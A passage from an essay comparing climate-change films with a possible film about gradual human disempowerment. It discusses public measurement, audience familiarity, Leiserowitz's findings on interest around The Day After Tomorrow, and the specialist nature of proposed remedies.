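Climate writers can also rely on decades of measurements and on an audience that has heard of the problem. Nobody has a comparable way to measure how much influence humans have over their society, and a film about drift would have to explain the whole idea. This unfamiliarity might make the film more powerful than another climate film, since most viewers would have no fixed opinion to defend, but it might also make the film easier to dismiss, because viewers couldn't check the story against anything they already knew.

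Climate change and gradual disempowerment differ most in what a worried viewer can do next. Environmental groups built websites for people who had seen *The Day After Tomorrow*, and they knew what to put on them. Leiserowitz found that public interest began to rise about ten days before the film opened and lasted until 19 days after, so the two sites that opened with the film missed the first week of interest. The remedies that Kulveit and colleagues propose for gradual disempowerment are mostly work for specialists, and a viewer can't do much of it. Somebody would have to do some of that work, such as drafting the insurance law, before a film came out.
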